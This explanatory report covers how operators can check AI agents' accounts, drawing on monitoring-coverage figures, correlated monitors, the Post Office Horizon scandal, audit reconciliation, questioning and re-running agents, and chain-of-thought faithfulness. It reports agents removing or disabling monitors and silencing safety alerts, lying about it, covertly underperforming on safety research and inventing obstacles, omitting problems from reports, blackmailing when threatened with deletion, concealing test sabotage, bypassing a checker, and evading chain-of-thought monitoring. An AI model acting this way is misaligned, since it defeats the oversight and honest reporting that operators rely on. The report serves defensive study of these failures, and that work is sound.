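Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor captures. CNA reports METR's October 2026 estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only GPT-5.5 and models at least as powerful.

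OpenAI's figure of 99.9% was higher, but it dates from March and covers coding traffic, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during their review.

Traffic that is eligible for monitoring can also go unmonitored. The reviewers found weaknesses that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

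The next table shows how coverage changes the meaning of a month without alerts. It assumes that the monitor catches 90% of incidents in the traffic it covers, and that incidents are independent of one another and equally common in covered and uncovered traffic.

| Coverage | Share of all incidents caught | Chance of no alert after one incident | Chance of no alert after three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
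| 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 3.4% |
| 94% | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

At 75% coverage, a single incident has about a one in three chance of producing no alert. An operator who receives no alerts can be fairly confident that there were few incidents, but not that there were none.

The assumption about uncovered traffic may be too optimistic. OpenAI said in March that its unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups, which may also lack other standard safeguards. The company has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched software with monitoring switched off, so that software could not trigger alerts, however high average coverage was.

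Customers can also have gaps in their monitoring without knowing it. OpenAI's monitoring doesn't cover requests sent through its Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks still apply. An operator whose agent uses that interface won't receive an alert from this monitor, whatever the agent does. Some requests sent through the newer Responses interface can trigger alerts but not an automatic stop.

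Operators should report coverage along with the number of alerts. A manager who reads "No alerts from 940 monitored runs, and 60 runs not monitored" knows to look at those 60 runs next.

### When two monitors miss the same incident

A second monitor catches more if it misses different incidents from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of incidents and their errors are independent, both will miss the same incident only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Two similar models may struggle with the same cases, which would raise that figure above 1%.

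Correlation measures how strongly their errors go together. Here it runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for monitors that always miss the same incidents. If each monitor misses a share p of incidents and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the share they both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The first term is the share they would both miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share that comes from their common weaknesses.

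| Correlation | Both miss | Missed by both, out of 1,000 incidents | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

A weaker monitor can be a better second monitor than a stronger one if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If the first monitor misses 10% of incidents and an independent second monitor misses 30%, the two together miss only 3%. If the second monitor also misses 10% but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the two together miss 5.5%. Any independent monitor that misses fewer than 55% of incidents would therefore be a better addition than the correlated one.

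An operator can estimate the correlation between two monitors' misses by planting faults, which are failures created on purpose. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 planted faults and their errors are independent, about two faults should get past both. If 11 do, the correlation is 0.5. This estimate may understate the problem if real incidents are harder to spot than the planted ones.

Monitors can also make correlated errors because they read the same transcript. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent's scaffolding dropped some of the model's replies from the transcript, so any number of monitors reading it would have missed those replies.

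### Do models judge their own kind leniently?

OpenAI has faced the objection that a misbehaving model might also decline to report another copy of itself. It answers that its most powerful models are currently the best monitors, but that it also runs other monitors, including older models, over the same work. Older models may be less capable, but they can still help if they make different mistakes from the newer ones.

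Two studies from earlier sections offer some evidence on whether AI judges are lenient toward themselves or models from the same developer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 was the judge, and on long tasks with ordinary instructions it found Claude Opus 5, from the same developer, deceptive far more often than it did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 judged its own responses and still found that it had hidden most of its failures when the file-reading tool was disabled.

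Neither judge consistently excused its own developer's models. But a lenient judge could still have missed some cases, so the true rates might have been even higher. To test this, researchers would need people to label the same transcripts, then compare how often each monitor missed incidents by its own developer's models and by others. The volunteers in Xu and colleagues' study checked only 100 decisions, too few to compare nine models reliably.

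Even a second model that isn't lenient may fail to help if it can't act on the problems it recognises. In the Slack case, the agent's subagent initially agreed that the safety alerts should stay on and warned against silencing them. When the lead agent changed its mind, the subagent carried out the order to silence them. It had no authority to refuse the change or tell anyone else. A monitor therefore shouldn't take instructions from the agent it is monitoring.

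### Settings and alert routes

The agent's account shouldn't have permission to change the monitor, its settings or the list of people who receive alerts. An instruction not to change them is weaker protection. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra loosened the requirement when it passed the work to a subagent, and both then read the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. If a task requires a change to monitoring, a person can approve it from a separate account.

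OpenAI requires a reviewer model, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its Codex coding agents. Auto-Review was already expected to block attempts to get around security measures, and OpenAI has now given it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. This is sensible, but relying on another model's judgement is still less reliable than running the agent under a user account that doesn't have permission to disable monitoring.

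Operators should also test the whole route from the monitor to a person. The "still running" signal described in the previous section wouldn't have revealed the problem in the Slack case, because the monitor was still running. A harmless daily test alert would have revealed it by failing to arrive. The person expecting that alert should have a way to report that it's missing without relying on the agent.

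### Monitoring whatever the agent launches

An agent can start subagents, programs and scheduled jobs that continue after it has finished, so monitoring has to cover these too. The safest arrangement is for the platform to attach a monitor automatically and start nothing without one. For each category of work, OpenAI plans to require a "monitoring safety case" (roughly, an argument that the monitoring is adequate) and to automatically shut down anything that falls short.

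The operator can find unmonitored programs by looking for any that are on the cloud provider's list of running programs but not on the monitor's list of programs it is reading. The agent shouldn't produce either list, since it might leave out a program it had forgotten starting.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes voluntary practices that three US government bodies, including the standards agency NIST, published on 16 October 2026. The bodies recommend sending agents' necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and testing controls before use, including by trying to defeat them. A gateway would also capture requests from programs the agent had launched, provided they had no other route out, but it wouldn't capture work that never touched the network.

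### A different kind of checker

The best second checker is often something other than a language model. In the Astra case, a short program could have checked that the monitor was present every time the user's software started. The result wouldn't have depended on why the agent had changed the code, so no explanation from the agent could have altered it. The program would have had to run somewhere the agent couldn't edit, because the project's own test had changed along with the code.

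Simple checks find only the problems somebody thought to check for, but a language model can detect unexpected ones, such as an agent applying a rule about chat messages to safety alerts. An operator can use both, and the two are less likely to fail together than two similar models reading the same transcript.

In the warehouse, a model could read the agent's transcript for failures that the shift report omits, while a separate program counts the loads crossing the weighing plate at door 3. If the agent lists 211 departures through that door and the plate recorded 212, the program can alert the manager before the last lorry leaves, even if nothing in the transcript looks suspicious.

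## How can a report of missing property or people be checked?

If a weighing plate records 212 loads and an agent lists 211, at least one figure is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Similarly, when money, stock or people are reported missing, they may really be missing, or the record of what should be there may be wrong. For years the British Post Office assumed its software's figures were right and prosecuted people who ran its branches for losses that had often never happened.

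### The Horizon cases

Horizon is accounting software, not AI. Post Office branches began using it in about September 1999. It calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and the postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office could demand the difference from the postmaster or prosecute them for theft, false accounting or fraud.

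The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, knew before the rollout that the software could show losses that didn't exist. It also found that some Post Office employees knew this or should have known. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate.

Suppose a customer pays in £500, and a fault enters the payment twice in the branch accounts. Horizon then shows that the drawer should hold £1,000, but the postmaster counts £500, so £500 appears to be missing. Recounting won't help her, because the error is in Horizon's figure. The customer's bank statement would reveal the mistake by showing only one payment.

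The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A postmaster might therefore have had to answer for an entry she had neither made nor seen.

Postmasters' admissions made the Horizon software look more reliable than it was. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall first. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, since a theft conviction would probably have meant immediate prison. The repayments and guilty pleas in the Post Office's files then appeared to confirm Horizon's figures. Like the agents' false confessions described earlier, these admissions partly reflected what the accuser already believed.

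The inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. Thirteen families believe that Horizon led a relative to suicide. Williams could not make a definitive finding on this, but considers it a real possibility. By 30 September 2026, compensation had reached about £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

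The number of convictions should have raised suspicion. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about eight a year to more than fifty. Horizon might have exposed thefts that the older accounts had missed, or it might have reported losses that had not occurred. The Post Office could have checked by looking for the money. If postmasters had stolen it, at least some of it should have turned up in their bank accounts or spending.

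The inquiry has not yet published its full analysis of who knew what. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes of his report were some months from completion.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer's record in court had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working correctly. A defendant can rebut this by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the side relying on the record must then prove that the software worked.

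In practice a defendant may need evidence that only the other side holds. The barrister Stephen Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the change reversed the burden of proof, because defendants now have to show why a court shouldn't trust the computer. A postmaster had no way to inspect Fujitsu's software, and the organisation accusing her had reason to defend it.

The government is cautious about introducing a new rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that a new rule wouldn't stop someone from misleading a court. The ministry also fears delays if prosecutors have to prove that every device works, since computer evidence appears in so many cases, including driving offences.

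Supporters of reform reply that other countries demand more. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a minister's letter, said in a March 2026 debate that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He added that these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning.

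A duty to prove reliability would do little to stop a prosecutor determined to hide a fault, but it would force a careless one to look for faults before going to court.

The presumption was still in place in March 2026. Parallel Parliament records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the test that applied before 2000, then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and withdrew that amendment too. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and he said this would leave the presumption in place.

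The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and video. Such a reform would presumably cover the warehouse agent's stock list but not the camera footage. The distinction is sensible for an operator too, although somebody still has to check that the camera's clock is right and that the footage is complete.

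A current dispute is about how much other evidence supported a computer's figures. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, and two convictions linked to it have gone to the Court of Appeal. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office opposes the appeals it has examined so far, arguing that it is unclear how far those cases relied on Capture and that other evidence may support the convictions. The government's advisory board on compensation rejects this argument and points out that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body, found a clear case that the convictions are unsafe.

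### Counting and matching

Auditors regularly check a company's records of itself, mainly by reconciliation, which means comparing two separately kept records of the same things and explaining every difference. Horizon's figures and the cash in the drawer were two such records, but the Post Office too often explained differences between them by blaming the postmaster.

Auditors compare a physical count with the inventory list in both directions. They pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves, which reveals listed goods that aren't there. They also pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list, which reveals unrecorded goods that a check from the list alone would miss.

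The people counting shouldn't know the expected figure, because someone who expects 930 may stop looking for mistakes on reaching 930. In a warehouse run by an AI agent, counters may simply confirm the agent's list if their handheld scanners show it, so paper sheets with blank spaces would be safer. The manager also has to stop pallets moving during the count, or record every movement, so that nobody counts a pallet twice or misses one in transit.

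Auditors check the expected figure by matching the order, the delivery and the payment. Suppose one of the warehouse's clients orders 24 pallets of tinned tomatoes. The dock worker signs for 20 and the supplier charges for 20, but the agent's stock list shows 24. The agent probably copied the order without checking what arrived, so the four "missing" pallets never reached the building. A search of the shelves would not have found them, and might have led the manager to suspect theft.

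Matching the three records works only if each has a different author. An agent that places the order, records the delivery and approves the payment can repeat the same wrong number three times. The manager can avoid this by having a person sign for deliveries on paper and having the supplier send its invoice directly to her accounts staff.

### Asking the other party

When someone else holds some of a company's property, the auditor has to ask the holder about it, which auditors call external confirmation. Under the international auditing standard ISA 505, the auditor controls the process, from choosing whom to ask to sending the request, and the holder replies directly to the auditor. A letter that the company passes on is weaker evidence, because the company could have changed or invented it.

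The wording of the request also matters. A busy clerk may say yes to "Please confirm that you collected 310 pallets" without checking, but has to look up the answer to "How many pallets did you collect, and what were their numbers?" Auditors sometimes ask for a reply only if the other party disagrees, but silence may then mean that nobody opened the letter.

Wirecard, a German payments company, is a well-known example of what can happen when confirmation doesn't come directly. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve its accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the balance sheet. Wirecard had claimed the money was in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not their customer and that documents suggesting otherwise were false. Within days Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

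EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements in earlier years, when the company claimed to hold much of this cash at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked that bank directly about the accounts. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee who supposedly held the money for the company. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud. That may be true, but a fraud that depends on forged bank documents is much harder to sustain if the auditor contacts the bank.

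An AI agent can control the messages between the operator and the other party even when no fraud is involved. In the warehouse, the agent may send the confirmation requests, read the replies and summarise them for the manager. If it misreads a reply, or sends a request to an address from its own faulty records, she is still relying only on the agent's account. She should take the carrier's phone number from the contract and have the answer sent to a mailbox that the agent can't open.

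In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office, with staff from Andon Labs restocking the shelves. The agent described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, but an actual employee pointed out that there was no such person. The agent also told customers, for a time, to send payments to an account that it had made up.

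The agent's own notes would have been a poor check on either claim, because the agent could have repeated the mistake in them. Andon Labs could settle the first claim immediately. For the second claim, comparing the shop's sales with its bank receipts would have shown sales with no matching payment. The experiment was too small to show how often agents make such errors with real stock, but it shows why an operator should ask the supplier.

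Outside records can also help replace data that an agent has destroyed. Crane, for example, began rebuilding PocketOS's lost records from payments and emails that nobody had kept as backups.

### The missing pallets

Suppose that the warehouse manager wants to check one hall at the end of the month. It began the month with 1,000 pallets and received another 240. The agent's record shows 310 dispatched. The expected stock is:

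1,000 + 240 − 310 = 930

Her staff count 918 pallets in the hall, 12 fewer than expected, but the agent has reported only four missing. She then asks the carriers directly how many pallets they collected, and their receipts add up to 316.

| | Using the agent's record | Using the carriers' receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received | 240 | 240 |
| Dispatched | 310 | 316 |
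| Expected | 930 | 924 |
| Counted | 918 | 918 |
| Unexplained | 12 | 6 |

The receipts explain half of the shortfall, because six pallets left the building without an entry in the agent's record. Another six remain unexplained.

The carriers' figure deserves some weight because a carrier that admits collecting a pallet becomes responsible for it. If the receipts had shown only 304, the manager would have had more reason to wonder whether a carrier was hiding a loss. She should still check that the carriers counted the pallets themselves, since a receipt copied from the agent's loading instruction adds no evidence.

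The manager has to compare pallet numbers to find out how many of the six unexplained pallets the agent missed. The agent reported four pallets missing, but those four may not be among the six. If they all are, the agent missed two, but if all four went out with the carriers, it missed all six.

Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose two of the 918 pallets in the hall don't match any entry on the corrected list of 924. Only 916 pallets then match the list, which leaves eight entries without a pallet. If the two unmatched pallets are listed ones with the wrong labels, six pallets are missing. If they came in an unrecorded delivery, eight are missing. The totals differ by six in both cases.

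The other figures need checking too. The opening stock of 1,000 is reliable if it came from last month's count, but if it came from the agent's list, some of the missing pallets may never have been there. The 240 can be checked against suppliers' delivery notes. A lorry that left around midnight on the last day may appear in this month's receipts and next month's dispatches, which would create a difference even though nothing was lost.

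After these checks, the manager can look for the remaining pallets in neighbouring halls, on camera footage and in the weighing plate's log. Until she finds an explanation, the incident record should call them "unexplained". Calling them "stolen" would be a guess that could seriously harm whichever forklift driver was on duty. The Post Office made this mistake when it treated a difference in the accounts as proof of dishonesty.

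### The missing person

The arithmetic is similar for people, but the manager can't wait for next month's receipts to explain a discrepancy. Suppose the fire alarm sounds early one morning. The building was empty before the shift, and the badge readers have since recorded 41 entries and 37 exits, so four people should still be inside. The agent reports three, and a supervisor who calls the roll at the assembly point also finds three.

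The roll call matches the agent's count, but it finds only people who can reach the assembly point and answer. It can't distinguish someone lying injured between two racks from someone who has gone home. If the supervisor read the names from the agent's list, the fourth person's name may never have been called, and the roll call's count of three would add little evidence to the agent's own.

The agent may have had a good reason to leave out the fourth person. It may have assumed her missing exit record was a misreading and corrected it, or taken a long gap between badge readings as a sign that she had left. But the manager can't establish where she is from either inference.

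In the United States, workplace safety rules require an employer's emergency plan to include procedures for accounting for all employees after an evacuation. OSHA, the regulator, advises employers to take a head count and then give the official in charge the names and last known locations of anyone they can't account for. It also tells them to plan for visitors and other people who aren't employees. A roll call can miss a contractor who isn't on a staff list.

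The manager should therefore treat the fourth person as missing until somebody locates her, because if she is inside and the manager assumes otherwise, nobody may look for her. A false alarm can still be harmful, since firefighters may enter a burning building to find someone who isn't there. Staff should tell the fire service what they know and keep trying to find her without going back inside.

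Several records can help, though none is conclusive without some knowledge of how it can fail.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Badge readings | Which badge passed a gate, and when | People share badges or follow others through a gate |
| Camera footage | Whether she walked out | Cameras have blind spots, and clothing can make people look alike |
| Phone | Whether it rings or connects to a network | She may have left it in a locker or a car |
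| Direct contact | That she is safe, and where she is | Somebody else may have answered a text message |

The manager should start with names, because totals can hide errors here too. Five people may have entered without badging out, while another left without a recorded entry. Entries would still exceed exits by four, but there would be five people to find. With only three at the assembly point, two would be missing.

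A record of where somebody used a card or phone can be badly wrong. Mason quotes James Christie, who bought a fish supper in Girvan, in Scotland. His bank statement recorded the payment at a café in Devon, 450 miles away. An agent searching for a missing worker could find a payment like this and report, with apparently good evidence, that she was safe on the other side of the country.

Speaking to her is much better evidence. A person should make the call, using a number from the staff file or her emergency contact, rather than ask the agent to send a message and report the reply. A colleague's memory of seeing her leave is useful to the fire service, but he may be thinking of the previous night.

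Employers can reduce the uncertainty in advance for people who work alone. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises employers to keep in touch with lone workers, for example at agreed intervals, and to check that they have returned to their base or home after finishing work. If the contractor had a call due at 06:00 and didn't answer, the manager would know to look for her before the agent's morning report arrived. The system that schedules the calls should alert a person when one is missed, and the agent shouldn't be able to mark a missed call as answered.

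If the fourth person is at home, the manager can call off the search, but she still has to find out how someone left without a recorded exit. Unless she corrects the count, the badge list will show one person too many the next time the alarm sounds.

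## What can questioning or re-running the system reveal?

The carriers' receipts showed the warehouse manager that six pallets had left without an entry in the agent's record, but not why the entries were missing. To find out, she has to question the agent, read the chain of thought it produced during the night, or run it again from just before the mistake. Re-running gives the best evidence of why an agent acted as it did, but none of these methods can replace a count of the shelves.

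### Asking the agent

Suppose pallet 3107 has disappeared from the stock list. It is a poor start to ask the agent "Why did you delete pallet 3107?" because the question assumes a deletion, and agents sometimes confess to faults they didn't commit. A better opening question is "What happened to pallet 3107 between 01:00 and 03:00?", which lets the agent answer that nothing happened.

The most useful questions have answers that the manager can look up. If she asks "Which scan made you remove the pallet, and when?", the agent should give a scan number that she can look for in the scanner's own log. If the agent invents a number, she can see that the log doesn't contain it. Asking "Are you sure the list is right?" will probably produce only reassurance.

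The manager should also ask before revealing what she knows. Suppose the weighing plate recorded a load at 01:43, and the agent has never had access to the plate's readings. If she asks for everything that passed through door 3 between 01:30 and 02:00, and the agent includes a load at 01:43, its answer has some independent support. If she mentions the reading first, the agent can work it into its account.

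A control question can test the agent's admissions. The manager could ask what went wrong with pallet 3108, which sat untouched all night. If the agent apologises for removing that one too, its admission about 3107 is weak evidence that it removed 3107.

An operator can also save an agent's session and copy it, which is impossible with a human witness. Each question can then go to a separate copy, so that no answer influences the next. The copies should have no access to tools, in case one of them accepts the blame and starts changing the stock list to fix the supposed error.

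Questions about a model's reasons are harder for it to answer accurately. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2.5 improve a company's email to investors. In the company's files, the model found that the main client was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority, and it added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers required a reason for each edit, the model cited protecting investors in every run with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem from the files cut the warnings to 35% of runs, about three times the effect of any other single change.

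The model had listed nearly every respectable reason, and the ones it gave most often were not the most influential. When Aditya and Gerson asked it to rank its five main motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experiment's result. Asking for a ranking may therefore work better than asking for a list, though this evidence comes from one model in one scenario.

Asking a model directly sometimes gets it to admit what it did, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Anthropic caught secretly replacing some of an experiment's data with zeros. But a denial proves little. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* that have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and don't confess to them when asked. The researchers trained the models not to confess, so the collection can't show how common such denials are in ordinary models.

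Questioning the system can help an operator check whether something happened and what it was, mainly by indicating where to look. The system's explanation of why it happened is only a suggestion until somebody tests it.

### Fresh copies and agreement

A model asked in a new conversation why it removed a pallet last night can't remember doing so. Using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training, so what an agent learned that night exists only in that session's text and any notes it saved. Without that text, a new copy can only guess what a model like it might have done. Giving it the transcript lets it interpret the events as another reader would, although it may share the tendencies that led to the mistake.

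Asking many copies of the system won't reveal an error in a summary they all repeat. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the session's summary is wrong about pallet 3107, and every copy repeats it. Ten copies will agree whether or not the summary is right, and the chance that they are all wrong is still 30%. If ten independent witnesses each had a 30% chance of making the same error, the chance of all ten making it would be about six in a million.

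Contradictions among copies can expose guessing, as Grok's did, but agreement shows only that the answer is stable. In 70 runs where Kimi K2.5 had warned the investors, Aditya and Gerson asked whether it had wanted to protect them or to use their power over the company. It said protection every time, which the researchers treated as supporting evidence rather than proof. Changing who received the email was a stronger test. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs but its landlords in only 11%, which fits a concern for people about to make a financial decision.

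### Reasoning written at the time

A chain of thought from the time of the incident has an advantage over any later explanation, because the agent produced it before anyone knew the outcome or accused it of anything. The reasoning can also help cause the agent's actions, since the model reads it when generating the next step. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. They also cite evidence that punishing models during training for writing such thoughts can teach them to hide the behaviour.

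The main weakness of a model's stated reasoning is omission. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

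How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A warehouse agent might similarly adopt a subagent's note that a pallet is "probably a duplicate" without recording that it relied on the note.

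Researchers have also found omissions without planting hints. One method is to ask two questions that can't have the same answer, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument probably isn't the real reason for the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length generally do better on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

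These experiments may make the chain of thought look less useful than it is. A hint that supplies the answer requires no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything. An agent that spends forty steps getting around a restriction probably needs written reasoning more. Still, the experiments show that an operator shouldn't rule out a cause just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

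A motive that a model states in its reasoning may have had no effect on its behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses tests in which models threatened with deletion blackmailed people. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. By contrast, removing an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's goals reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate from 86% to 18%.

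### What newer models write

OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from Astra's system card. Across more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI asked models to alter their chain of thought in specified ways. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

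These figures measure whether a model can control its reasoning when told to, not how often it does so unprompted, so they aren't comparable with the hint experiments. But Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks had no chain of thought, only tool calls, so those transcripts would show an investigator what the agent did but not why.

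The chain of thought can also be present but uninformative. OpenAI researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to OpenAI's report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform.

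In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also states that the new model is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Both changes make an operator more dependent on evidence from outside the model.

The chain of thought is still a good source of hypotheses about why an agent acted. It can also help establish what happened, for example by showing that the agent had noticed an empty scan before it listed the pallet as present. *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the chain of thought first and then testing the resulting explanations by changing the agent's surroundings.

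### Running the agent again

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions, and a single re-run shows little. An investigator instead restores the agent to the moment before the act, runs it from that point many times, and counts how often the act recurs. The investigator then changes one factor and counts again.

Suppose the warehouse agent removed pallet 3107 from the list as a duplicate and didn't mention this in its 06:00 report. Its instructions limit the report to ten lines and include a sentence praising reports with no losses. An engineer restores the session to its state at 05:55 and runs three versions 100 times each.

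| Version | Reports that omit the removal |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 40 of 100 |
| Praise replaced with a neutral sentence | 12 of 100 |
| Ten-line limit removed | 38 of 100 |

Replacing the praise reduced omissions by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 40. The two-point difference for the line limit could easily be chance, though the test is too small to rule out a real effect of 10 points. With ten runs of each version, even four omissions in one version and one in the other would have been weak evidence.

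The engineer can now say that the praise made an omission more than three times as likely. That supports an explanation of why the agent left out the removal, and it suggests a simple fix. It doesn't prove that the praise caused this particular omission, because the agent also left out the removal in 12 runs without it. It also doesn't help anyone find the pallet. A re-run shows what the agent tends to do from a given starting point, but establishing that something happened, and what it was, still depends on records from that night.

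To re-run an incident, the operator needs at least the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* Outside services are harder to restore. The engineer can't send real loading instructions to a haulier 300 times, so a program or another model has to simulate the replies. If the simulated replies differ from the real ones, the agent's behaviour may differ too.

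The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the email task might be a simulation, but it behaved almost identically when it did not write this. That result may not hold for other models. OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests that changed the explanation

In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note apparently left by an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the copy had made the test too easy, to prevent models from being accurately assessed for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

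R1's false answers seem to have depended more on who wrote the note than on any objection to the weapons. In its chain of thought, R1 often reasoned that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently. When the researchers changed the author to a whistleblowing developer and kept the weapons, the rate of false answers fell to 7.4%. The same change reduced the rate in other models by at most half.

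The researchers also checked whether R1 had misunderstood the question. When they changed the note to say that the earlier copy had altered the test for fun, R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs. Finally, they made R1 regenerate sentences about the earlier copy while it was reasoning, which reduced false answers from 46.9% to 33%. Those sentences had therefore contributed to the deception, though changing the author had a much larger effect.

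A factor can matter even if changing it alone has little effect, so an investigator who tests only that change could wrongly dismiss it. In the investor email, changing the location of the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi K2.5's warning rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be due to chance. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to warn, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

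Changing only one thing can also be hard. For example, replacing a sentence about praise may alter the tone of the whole prompt. Aditya and Gerson partly checked for this by reading the reasons the model gave after each change. When they removed the ethical problem, the model stopped giving human rights as a reason, as it should have.

### Mistake or intent?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* classes a harmful action as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because a simple block on dangerous commands may stop a confused agent, but a determined one would look for a way round it.

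The article describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a checking program to some software. The program then blocked the work until many existing errors were fixed. In 13% of runs, the model worked around this requirement, against its instructions. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers then let the model choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. A model hiding something should have preferred a narrow review after cheating, but they found no such pattern. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was working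 against its developer. They also warned that the model might have misunderstood the test or recognized its purpose.

OpenAI's work on Astra shows that a comparison can identify what triggers a behavior without establishing the motive. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or AI capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety description and 16% under the capabilities description. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. thezvi reports that Marcus Williams saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams thought it simpler to suppose that Astra found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

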